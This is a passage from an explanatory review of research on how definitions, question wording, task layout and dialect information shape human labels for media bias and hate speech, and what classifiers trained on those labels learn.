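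The average response to "This article is biased" was −0.66, a slight disagreement. But when raters used a scale from not favoring a side to favoring one, the average was 1.50. A project that used the second wording would therefore seem to find more bias than one that used the first, although both might call their data media bias labels.

Readers also agreed more on some questions than on others. Spinde and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between articles rather than between readers of the same article. The figure was 48% for whether the author supported or opposed the article's topic, about 20% for "How biased is the article?" and zero for whether the article would affect another person's attitude. It seems that readers can find the author's position in the text but mostly have to guess how an article would affect someone else.

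These results don't show that the wording of a question changes how people perceive an article. Everyone answered every question, so a reader could have formed one impression of the article and given different answers because the questions asked about different things. To test the effect of a definition, researchers need to show different definitions to different people.

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans different definitions of bias and asked them to rate news articles. They studied four kinds of bias: linguistic, gender, political and context bias, which concerns what an article leaves out or adds. For each kind, they took three concepts from the research literature and wrote a short and a long definition of each, making 24 definitions. Each participant saw one definition per kind and rated six articles from 1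 to 6 for how strongly they agreed that the article contained that bias. Together, the participants rated all 300 articles under every definition.

Linguistic bias showed the largest differences.

| Definition of linguistic bias | Example shown to raters | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice that nudges readers to like or dislike someone | "Police crushed a mob after midnight." | 3.77 |
| Grammar that shifts or hides responsibility | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." | 3.40 |
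| Demeaning or stigmatizing labels for people | "The neighborhood is being overrun by junkies." | 2.97 |

The definition alone moved the average by 0.8 points on a six-point scale. Some of that shift is unsurprising because the first definition is broader. It includes labels among the word choices that can nudge a reader, so calling people "junkies" would count under both the first definition and the third, while "crushed a mob" fits the first much better. But rubrics in real projects also differ in breadth, and their users may not notice if the result is called "linguistic bias" in each case.

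For gender bias, raters gave an average of 2.33 when the definition concerned who gets quoted as an expert, and about 2.02 when it concerned stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. The differences for political and context bias were only about 0.2 points. Wessel and colleagues also found that ratings of borderline articles changed most for three of the four kinds of bias. This is partly because an average close to 1 has little room to change.

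A longer definition made almost no difference. It significantly changed the ratings only for linguistic bias, where the average rose from 3.24 to 3.50. This result can be reconciled with that of Röttger and colleagues because the two experiments added different kinds of detail. Wessel and colleagues lengthened their definitions of media bias with more explanation and two more examples of the same thing, and deliberately left out edge cases and counterexamples. Detailed hate speech guidelines are meant to settle the cases that a short definition leaves open. A longer definition that settles no new cases probably does little for raters.

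People given the same definition still often disagreed about the same article. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for political bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The choice of concept explained 4.4% of the variation in linguistic bias ratings, its largest share for any of the four types of rating. A definition can therefore shift a dataset's average rating even if it does little to predict how a particular person will rate a particular article. The question may have contributed to the disagreement because it began with "In my opinion", which encourages people to use their own judgment as well as the definition.

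### Telling raters about dialect

A definition can also fail because raters don't know enough about the language in a post. African American English is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in this dialect just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, scored the first version 95% for toxicity and the second below 10%.

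Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in the human labels in two widely used collections of tweets. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a set of about 25,000 tweets, and of 0.35 with the label "abusive" in a set of about 100,000.

Dialect was much more weakly correlated with labels for hate itself. The correlation was slightly negative in the smaller dataset and 0.14 in the larger one. When the researchers excluded tweets containing variants of one reclaimed slur, the correlation in the larger dataset fell to about 0.05. A rubric line about that word might therefore have removed most of the link between dialect and the "hateful" label in that dataset, although the link with "abusive" would have remained.

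The researchers then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that raters had considered inoffensive, the first classifier marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the corresponding figures were 26% and 4.5%. In a separate collection of tweets, both classifiers were also about twice as likely to apply these labels to African American English. In another collection, where users had reported their own race, the first classifier marked 20% of tweets by African American users and 13.5% of tweets by white users as offensive.

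Calling the gap in those separate collections a bias requires assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Sap and colleagues state this assumption openly. The comparison of errors requires weaker assumptions because it uses only tweets that the raters had not called offensive. If the raters had called too many harmless tweets in the dialect offensive, the true error rate would be even higher.

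The next experiment varied the instructions given to separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. The groups rated 1,351 tweets, and each tweet received five ratings per group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

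| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race significantly lowered how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets.

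Sap and colleagues call this priming, but besides reminding workers about dialect, the instructions told them that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that are harmless in African American English. One table of sample answers marked a black speaker's joke about losing a basketball game as not toxic. This amounts to a new rule for difficult cases, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of thinking about dialect. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers differed greatly from what the researchers wanted might get fewer tasks, which gave them a reason to rate as the instructions suggested. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

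A follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that raters' race did not affect how they rated posts in African American English, but that those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate such posts as racist. Recruiting more black raters might therefore change the labels less than expected, although a clearer instruction could still help.

Sap and colleagues showed that models learn the pattern in the original labels and that new instructions change the labels, but they did not train a classifier on the new labels. Other researchers have trained models after changing whether raters answer factual or normative questions, how the task is laid out, or which legal definition applies.

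### Whether a rubric should suppress disagreement

Detailed guidelines can remove most disagreement between raters, and some researchers regard this as a loss. They argue that people who disagree about hate speech often understand the post equally well. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence from posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Raters had highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted at least 30% of the words that either had highlighted. Raters who disagreed shared no fewer words than raters who agreed, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of disagreement.

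Most projects still reduce such disagreements to one label by majority vote. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) describe an example from earlier work in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and two women find it offensive. The statement is therefore labeled inoffensive, and a classifier trained on that label never learns that both women objected. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, argues that majority votes typically favor a Western, white and male perspective.

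Guidelines may hide a minority view even before anyone votes. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, argue that raters who are busy applying rules come to see their own history as a bias to suppress, even when it would help them understand a post. They tested the opposite approach with 104 raters and 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Before labeling, 60 of the raters read about a related public dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrates a minority's religious holiday. They then discussed their own experience with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short first-person story that they could reread while labeling. The other 44 labeled the posts without this preparation. Neither group had to apply a prescribed definition of harm.

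Raters who had discussed their experience called posts "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the other group. Agreement was low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 among raters who had discussed their experience and 0.11 among the others. Munir and colleagues see the lower agreement as a success, because they wanted to bring out different readings. Some raters may have guessed that the researchers were looking for harm. The lower agreement is some evidence against this, since a shared hint should push people towards the same answer, but it doesn't rule it out. The researchers used synthetic posts that they had selected because people with different experiences would plausibly read them differently, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

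The usual reply is that a moderation system has to apply one rule. Even when users disagree about a post, the platform must either remove it or leave it up, and two people who post the same sentence can reasonably expect the same treatment. Practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) also give practical reasons for consistency. One said that people break rules more often when they don't know what is acceptable, and another said that slow, inconsistent enforcement encourages scammers. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let people see the chosen view and challenge it. A majority vote among raters who follow their own opinions also imposes one view, but leaves it unwritten.

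The reply makes a convincing case for a single rule but doesn't settle whose views the rule should reflect. Raters can consistently apply a rule that draws on a minority's knowledge. The dialect instructions in the experiment by Sap and colleagues, for example, gave every rater the same information about how African Americans use certain words. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that choosing one view risks disregarding minorities if marginalized people have no part in writing the guidelines.

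Including a minority's view is harder when its members disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that attitudes towards reclaimed slurs vary within the communities that use them, so a rule that defers to their members would not settle which posts are acceptable.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It infers the unwritten rules that different demographic groups seem to follow when judging whether content is safe, then adds the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. But each added rule can only make content count as less safe, so the method would help the women who objected to the remark about the kitchen but not speakers of African American English, whose complaint is that raters find too much of their language offensive.

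A project can also collect both kinds of judgment. Dehghan and colleagues had raters sort Turkish tweets into categories of hate speech under detailed guidelines, and separately rate from 0 to 10 how hateful each tweet seemed to them. The guidelines classed "Kurdish education is unacceptable" as hate speech, which some fluent speakers would surely dispute. Raters usually agreed about swearing and threats but often disagreed about discriminatory statements like this one, even after the researchers repeatedly refined the guidelines. Rubric writers can use personal ratings to find out which statements divide people before deciding how everyone should label them.

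## Experiments that retrain a model on each set of labels

New instructions can change raters' labels, but a classifier trained on the new labels might still learn much the same thing as one trained on the old ones. Researchers test this by having different groups of raters label the same items under different instructions, training one model on each group's labels, and running the models on new items. Most researchers then score each model against labels they treat as correct, so the scores depend on whose labels they use. A model that has perfectly learned a narrow definition will look inaccurate if the test labels follow a broad one.

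### Asking about features or about violations

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) kept the criteria the same and changed the question they asked labelers. They wrote four short codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The forum guidelines, for example, banned threats, obscene language and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labeled every item in each condition.

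Workers in the first condition never saw the code. They only said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a worker had said yes to at least one. These are factual labels. In the second condition, workers read the code and said whether the item broke it, then marked the features that justified their answer. These are normative labels. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind "descriptive", but they don't mean descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view.)

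Logically, the two methods should produce the same labels, but the factual questions produced more violation labels under all four codes. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for the clothing and comment codes and between 15 and 20 points for the meal and dog codes.

The researchers also tested each item separately and found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features workers often disagreed about, the share was 63%. The 3.5% figure means little by itself because, at the usual 5% threshold, such a test can flag up to 5% of items by chance even if the question makes no difference. The evidence for an effect on comments is the average gap across all 2,000 of them. With 20 answers on each side, the test detects only large differences, so it may well understate the share of meals affected.

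Part of the gap could arise because three questions give a worker three chances to say yes. If workers wrongly reported each absent feature 10% of the time, independently, 27% of harmless items would count as violations. But workers who knew the code also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which the extra chances can't explain. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the rules could harm someone in a way that wrongly calling it large would not.

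Another possible explanation is that workers who saw the code knew what the labels were for. They might, for example, judge "high skin exposure" differently for an office than for a party. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the factual questions along with context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap between factual and normative labels remained. The context made no significant difference to the factual labels for meals and dogs, but for comments it raised the share of affected items from about 4% to 10%.

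The researchers then trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the clothing, meals and dogs, and a small language model called ALBERT on the comments, once with each kind of label. They scored both versions on new items against normative labels. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations under every code. Corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data would have reduced accuracy about as much. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. But accuracy on comments varied a lot between training runs, and the gap was not significant under every test.

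The choice of test labels favored the models trained on normative labels. That choice is reasonable if the goal is to predict what people would call a violation, but it makes the accuracy gap less surprising. The false alarms are better evidence of propagation, because models trained on stricter labels became stricter themselves. The effect would probably be a different size on ordinary data, since the researchers picked items in which a prohibited feature was arguably present.

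This experiment shows that a rubric's author can get a stricter model by changing the question raters answer, even if every criterion stays the same. Because both questions used the same criteria, it doesn't show what happens when the author swaps one definition of hate speech for another. The result fits Ross and colleagues' finding that people given no definition would leave up more than half of the tweets they call hate speech. A platform that asks raters "Is this hateful?" and deletes whatever they mark would probably delete more than if it asked them which posts break its rules.

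### One definition on five screen layouts

Even the arrangement of questions on a screen can change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to one of five layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. All raters read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could reread the definitions at any time. Each tweet received three ratings per layout.

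| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind. Raters could tick both boxes, but some may have stopped after one. Others may have thought harder about the distinction because they saw the two options side by side. Raters who went through their tweets twice may also have become tired or bored. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

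Question order also mattered in earlier work. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 raters label 20 tweets. Kern and colleagues report that raters applied the hate speech label 46.6% of the time when they were asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% of the time when they were asked about offensive language first. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that the order of the items also changes raters' judgments.

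These results give a benchmark for judging the effect of a definition. The highest and lowest shares of hate speech labels in the table differ by 6.7 percentage points, and the average difference between two layouts is 3.4 points, although the definition never changed. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, showing raters Twitter's definition lowered the share by about eight points. A gap of that size between two datasets could come largely from how each project laid out its screens. The benchmark is only approximate, because Kern and colleagues chose tweets on which earlier raters had disagreed to varying degrees, and layout probably matters less for an ordinary sample. Task design also affects language models. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that it changed their labels for 3,000 tweets more than five versions of a task changed human labels.

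Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times with different random starting points. Models did not score best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, which suggests that the layouts did not each teach BERT a different notion of hate speech. For some measures, the choice of test labels affected the score much more than the choice of training labels did.

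The models' predictions also agreed with one another more than the labels had. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts was 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the predictions. This is probably because much of the disagreement between the labels was noise from having only three raters per tweet, and BERT learned mostly what the five sets had in common. For offensive language, predictions from the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with those of the other four models (0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed among themselves (0.86 to 0.90). The single-screen labels had also differed most from the other sets, so the difference in layout does seem to have affected the models' predictions here.

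Two limitations of the study make the size of this effect hard to judge. Kern and colleagues didn't test any layout with two separate groups of raters, so it is unknown how much two models would have differed just because different people supplied the labels. They also compared the models by accuracy and agreement instead of by the share of tweets each marked as hateful, so their results don't show how much of the 6.7-point gap in the labels carried over to the models' predictions.

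### New definitions for old datasets

The doctoral thesis *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech* (Korre, 2025) came closer to changing only the definition. Crowdworkers relabeled texts from three public collections of harmful language, using one of five terms with its definition: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of these four. The examples in the instructions stayed the same. Agreement was low throughout, but the two broadest terms, "toxic" and "any of the four", gave more consistent results from batch to batch.

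Korre then trained BERT on the original labels and used the new ones only for testing. The experiment shows how much a model's score depends on the labels used to test it, but it can't show what a model learns from a new definition. The table gives the results for a classifier trained on the hate speech labels of one collection of tweets and tested on other tweets from that collection.

| Test labels | Accuracy |
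|---|---|
| Original labels | 82% |
| Relabeled as toxic or not | 75% |
| Relabeled as abusive or not | 63% |
| Relabeled as offensive or not | 64% |
| Relabeled as hateful or not | 64% |
| Relabeled as any of the four or none | 76% |

Accuracy dropped by 18 points for "hateful", the same as for "offensive". The result for "hateful" is surprising because Korre had taken that definition from the team that built the collection. If the definition largely determined the labels, accuracy should have stayed close to 82%.

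The two datasets share a definition but their labels still differ greatly, so other differences between the labeling projects must account for that drop. Korre used new raters and instructions. Kern and colleagues, who worked with tweets from the same collection, note that the original task treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive.

The higher scores for broad terms are also ambiguous. Korre points out that broad categories may be easier for raters and models, and that the training data may also have matched them better. If people and models do well only with broad terms, they may be missing the finer distinctions that a definition was supposed to draw.

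### Three countries' hate speech laws

In another experiment, Korre trained a separate model for each definition. Three experts, two trained in law and one in criminology, read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. They then judged whether 100 tweets that an earlier project had labeled hateful could be prosecuted under each country's laws. The work took about ten hours, partly because the experts had to study more legal material and look up slang and hashtags.

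The table shows how many tweets all three, two, one or none of the experts considered prosecutable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance.

| Law | Three | Two | One | None | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

The experts cast 76 out of a possible 300 individual votes for prosecution under Greek law, 76 under Italian law and 68 under UK law. The three definitions cover different tweets, although these totals make them look almost equally strict. Korre observes that the Italian law omits gender, so attacks on women that might be punishable in Greece or the UK mostly fall outside it. The experts also considered some attacks on immigrants prosecutable under UK law but not under the other two. These differences partly cancel out in the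 totals.

The experts disagreed even though they had a legal text to apply. Two saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", while the third considered it prosecutable in light of the political climate and the planned wall on the US–Mexico border. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and Korre concludes that the instructions should have specified whether to consider such background.

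*Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reproduces the experts' instructions, which put the three laws in adjacent columns of a spreadsheet. An expert could therefore judge a tweet under all three laws at once. Using the same experts for every law is an advantage, but judging the laws side by side may have encouraged them to look for contrasts or to repeat the same answer across the row.

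Korre fine-tuned four BERT-type models for each law, training each model on 99 tweets to predict how many experts, from zero to three, would call the remaining tweet prosecutable. Korre repeated this until every tweet had been the test case. The best model for each law was off by an average of 0.54 (Greece), 0.44 (Italy) and 0.48 (UK). Always answering "zero" would have given errors of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.68, so the models learned something even from so few examples.

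Korre scored each model only against the labels for its own law. With 99 training examples, a direct comparison of the Greek, Italian and UK versions on the same new tweets would have been very noisy anyway. To get more data, Korre had a language model, Qwen2, label another 1,000 tweets, but every classifier trained on the filtered results did worse than one that always predicted "zero".

### Language models and revised policies

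The models in all of these experiments are small and old. A current language model might learn a new definition from fewer examples, or it might keep applying the meaning of hate speech it had already learned. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* gives one reason to expect that a current model would keep the old meaning. It found that fine-tuning drew two language models towards the categories' original meanings and made them little or no better at following reassigned definitions. The newer studies described below use language models in related experiments, but none repeats the basic design with a separate model for each definition.

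In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used real posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform that employs them. Twenty moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. The researchers then added exemptions to the policy, such as one for factual remarks about one person that don't generalize to a whole gender. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts, so s, the share of items labeled differently under the two definitions, was 20%. Every change lowered a post's risk level, since exemptions can't raise it.

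Before the revision, a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.5 had an average precision of 77.2% and recall of 76.6% across the four levels. (Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the posts at a level that the model finds.) Against the revised labels, these fell to 65.1% and 65.6%. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they had retrained the model on the new labels, so the drop is hard to interpret.

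A rough calculation suggests that the models hadn't seen the new labels. Suppose a model keeps applying the old policy and matches the old labels about 77% of the time. The 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same then contribute about 62 percentage points to its accuracy on the new labels. On the other 20%, the model is right only where an old mistake matches the new label, which adds at most about 5 points. Its expected accuracy is therefore between 62% and 66%, and the reported figures fall within that range. If the models did see the new labels, they learned surprisingly little from them.

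Lu and colleagues' system instead classifies a post by finding up to 16 similar posts in a library of labeled cases and taking a vote of their labels. After the researchers updated the library's labels, the system's precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. So relabeling the library can be enough to make the system apply a new definition, without retraining or policy text in a prompt, at least when thousands of relabeled examples are available.

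In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) varied the definition most. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, a company that sells moderation tools. The team started with a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, including hate speech, and wrote four stricter or more permissive versions of it. For some kinds of harm, they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave about 15 to 25 versions per policy. A labeling tool based on GPT-4 applied every version to the same texts, and people reviewed the doubtful cases.

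The team then trained one nine-billion-parameter language model on all of these contradictory labels, with the relevant policy attached to each example. Since the same text could be hateful under one policy and acceptable under another, the model could not succeed by learning one general idea of hate speech. On texts and policy versions held back from training, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment. In an outside test, *To Jev or Not?* (2026) gave the model the definitions behind four existing datasets, and the model's agreement with the labels fell on three of them.

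CoPE shows that training can make a model responsive to small changes in a definition. But its model reads the policy each time it labels a text, which a conventional classifier does not do. The policies were also unusually clear, because the team revised each one until two differently worded versions produced nearly the same labels. Definitions that leave more to judgment may not shape a model's labels as predictably.

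Other studies also train a separate model on each set of labels, but they vary who supplies the labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), models trained on a language model's labels scored higher than models trained on human labels. According to the study, these scores are not directly comparable because the test labels also differed. A model can score higher simply because its test labels are more consistent.

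Studies that change only the definition of a contested concept and then retrain are thus very rare. Korre's experiment with three laws comes closest, but it used 100 tweets and did not directly compare the models' outputs. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes one obstacle, which is that platforms often can't feasibly relabel their old data after revising a guideline. Labeling need not be prohibitively expensive for researchers, though. Balagopalan and colleagues paid workers just under $24,000 for all the labels in their four settings. CoPE's training data, in which the same texts have labels under many versions of a policy, already provides much of the material for a larger test. Training a separate small classifier on each version and comparing their outputs would measure g, the share of a change in labels that a model learns. It would not measure how faithfully human raters apply each definition,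 since a language model supplied most of those labels.

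## Audits of hate speech datasets and the classifiers trained on them

Few experiments change only the definition and then retrain the classifier, so much of the evidence comes from audits of existing datasets. Auditors compare a dataset's written definition with its labels, or with the behavior of a classifier trained on those labels. These comparisons can show that a classifier departs from the definition on a certain kind of post, but finding out why is much harder.

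### Six definitions of hate speech

Khurana and colleagues proposed five questions that a definition of hate speech should answer: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, whether it matters who is speaking, how the text must refer to the group, and what consequences, such as violence or discrimination, the text must be likely to have.

The speaker can matter because members of a group sometimes reclaim slurs used against them, and because Dutch law gives politicians extra freedom in political debate. The reference to the group separates hate speech from other abuse. Under these criteria, "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, but adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech.

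Three of the same researchers later applied these criteria to six widely used English datasets in *DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024). The table draws on the definitions they collected. The verdicts on "Men are pigs" come from reading each definition literally, not from the datasets' labels.

| Dataset | Possible targets | Dominant groups | "Men are pigs" | Texts labeled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
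| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | Minorities, with a focus on racism and sexism | Excluded | Not hateful | 32% |
| Davidson (2017) | Any "targeted group" | Not mentioned | Left to the rater | 6% |
| Founta (2018) | Groups defined by race, religion, gender and similar attributes | Not mentioned | Probably hateful | 5% |
| Measuring Hate Speech (2020) | Groups protected by US hate crime law | Included | Probably hateful | 26% |
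| HateXplain (2021) | A list of groups that includes men | Included | Probably hateful | 30% |
| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech (2021) | Vulnerable or marginalized groups | Excluded | Not hateful | 54% |

The definitions also differ in what counts as an attack. Waseem and Hovy list eleven tests and require a tweet to meet only one, such as criticizing a minority without a well-founded argument or supporting the hashtag #BanIslam. Their definition limits the targets but counts a very broad range of statements as attacks. Davidson's team told raters that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Founta's definition repeats much of Davidson's wording and adds a list of attributes. HateXplain's definition lists the possible targets but not what someone has to say about them for it to count as hate speech.

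The projects also collected their texts in different ways. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for seventeen terms they considered hateful, while Davidson's team used a crowdsourced dictionary of hate speech. For Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, people wrote new texts designed to fool a classifier. These collection methods probably explain much of the difference between 6% and 54% in the last column, so the percentages don't measure how strict each definition is.

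### Labels that share a name but not a meaning

A developer might want to combine several of these datasets, since they all label hate speech or something close to it. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) tested whether such labels are interchangeable across six datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's and a large set of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released for a competition.

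They converted the words in each text into numerical vectors, which are similar for words used in similar ways. They averaged these vectors for each category and measured the distances between the averages. Davidson's "hate speech" was closer to the Wikipedia category "identity hate" than to hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's data. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to "toxic" Wikipedia comments than to the "misogynous" category of a dataset about misogyny.

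These distances partly reflect the topics of the posts. If two projects used the same definition, but one collected posts about immigration and the other collected posts about football, their hate speech categories could still be far apart.

Fortuna and colleagues also ran the datasets through Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity detector. For each category, they measured how well the detector distinguished texts in that category from harmless ones in the same dataset. Its F1 score for hate speech was higher on Davidson's data than on HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women, and lower still on the Wikipedia comments. They took this to confirm that each dataset has its own "flavor of hate speech".

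However, F1 also depends on how common hate speech is in the test data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In Davidson's data, about 26% of the texts in this comparison are hateful, which would give an F1 of 0.82. If only 1% were hateful, the same detector, using the same definition, would produce about six false alarms for every correct detection, and its F1 would fall to 0.24. Fortuna and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion and name differences in definitions, differences in samples and inconsistent labeling as possible causes.

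The labels in the Wikipedia data are clearly inconsistent. The guidelines treat obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate as kinds of toxicity, so every comment with one of those labels should also be labeled "toxic". But 317 comments labeled "obscene" and 301 labeled "insult" were not.

Datasets can also use different names for similar categories. Founta's dataset has a category called "abusive", but *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) renames it "offensive" because the definitions of the two terms are hard to tell apart and the raters could not distinguish them either. In other datasets, "abusive" is an umbrella term that includes hate speech. Anyone who merges datasets by label name will therefore combine some categories that have different meanings and leave some equivalent ones under separate labels.

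### Testing classifiers against their own definitions

DefVerify is a procedure for checking whether a classifier follows the definition behind its training data. For example, it could check whether a classifier trained on Dynamically Generated Hate Speech follows that dataset's guidelines, which explicitly exclude attacks on white people from the definition.

First, the researchers use the 2022 criteria to split the definition into parts, leaving out the speaker because the datasets don't contain that information. They mark each part as included, excluded or not mentioned, and make no prediction about parts that aren't mentioned. This dataset's definition includes insults to groups and excludes dominant groups.

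Next, the researchers needed test sentences that isolate each part of a definition. They started from HateCheck, a collection of short, simple sentences for finding weaknesses in hate speech detectors, and tagged each one with the group it targets, the way it refers to the group and what it incites. These tags let the correct answer vary with the definition. For example, the same attack on white people should count as hateful for a model trained on HateXplain but not for one trained on Dynamically Generated Hate Speech. HateCheck originally had no attacks on dominant groups, so the researchers added some on men and white people. They also added sentences that are offensive but not hateful, such as insults to individuals.

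They then trained two small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, five times on each dataset and ran them on the test sentences. Because the sentences are straightforward, the researchers expected at least 80% accuracy wherever a definition gave a clear answer.

| Training data | Expected from the definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Flag racism and sexism, ignore attacks on dominant groups | Missed much of the racism and sexism, ignored attacks on dominant groups |
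| Davidson | Flag incitement to violence or hatred, and insults to groups | Did well only on violence |
| Founta | Flag incitement to hatred and insults to groups | Mediocre on both, with many false alarms |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flag attacks on all protected groups, including dominant ones | Missed many attacks on both kinds of group |
| HateXplain | Flag attacks on the listed groups, including dominant ones | Missed most hateful sentences |
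| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Flag attacks on marginalized groups, ignore attacks on dominant ones | Did well on most, but flagged attacks on white people |

So most of the models missed content that their definitions explicitly covered. The models trained on Waseem and Hovy's data didn't flag attacks on men and white people, which their definition excluded. But this is weak evidence that they had learned the exclusion, because a model that rarely flags anything will also rarely flag what its definition excludes.

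The models did reasonably well on held-out texts from their own datasets, with average F1 scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.83, so the training had not simply failed. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the data but not the intended definition. Part of the drop could also come from the change in style, since most of the models were trained on real social media posts and the test consists of short, artificial sentences.

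The set of available labels also mattered. Three of the datasets have a separate category for offensive or abusive texts. When the researchers removed that category and retrained the models, accuracy rose for most aspects of hate speech, although the definition of hate speech had not changed. One possible reason is that the models had been classifying hateful sentences as merely offensive. Another is that the removal changed the balance of the training data. In Davidson's dataset, for example, it raised the share of hateful tweets from 6% to about 26%.

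### Why a model flagged attacks on white people

To look for the causes of these failures, the researchers searched the training data for relevant words. In Dynamically Generated Hate Speech, 746 training texts with the word "white" were labeled hateful and 394 were not. Many of these texts expressed white superiority. The researchers tentatively suggest that because "white" appeared mostly in hateful texts, the model learned to associate the word with hate, even when white people were the target.

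If this is right, the raters could have followed the definition perfectly. A text claiming that white people are superior to everyone else attacks other groups, so it counts as hateful. But a model trained on many such texts, and on few insults to white people that the definition treats as harmless, has little chance to learn that the label depends on which group is attacked.

The counts fit this explanation but don't establish it. About 65% of the texts containing "white" were hateful, only somewhat more than the 54% in the whole dataset. For "man", the figure was 46%, and the model did not make the same mistake with attacks on men. A keyword count also can't show how many of the 746 texts attacked white people and had received the wrong label. To test the explanation, researchers could add insults to white people labeled "not hateful", retrain the model and see whether the false alarms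 disappear.

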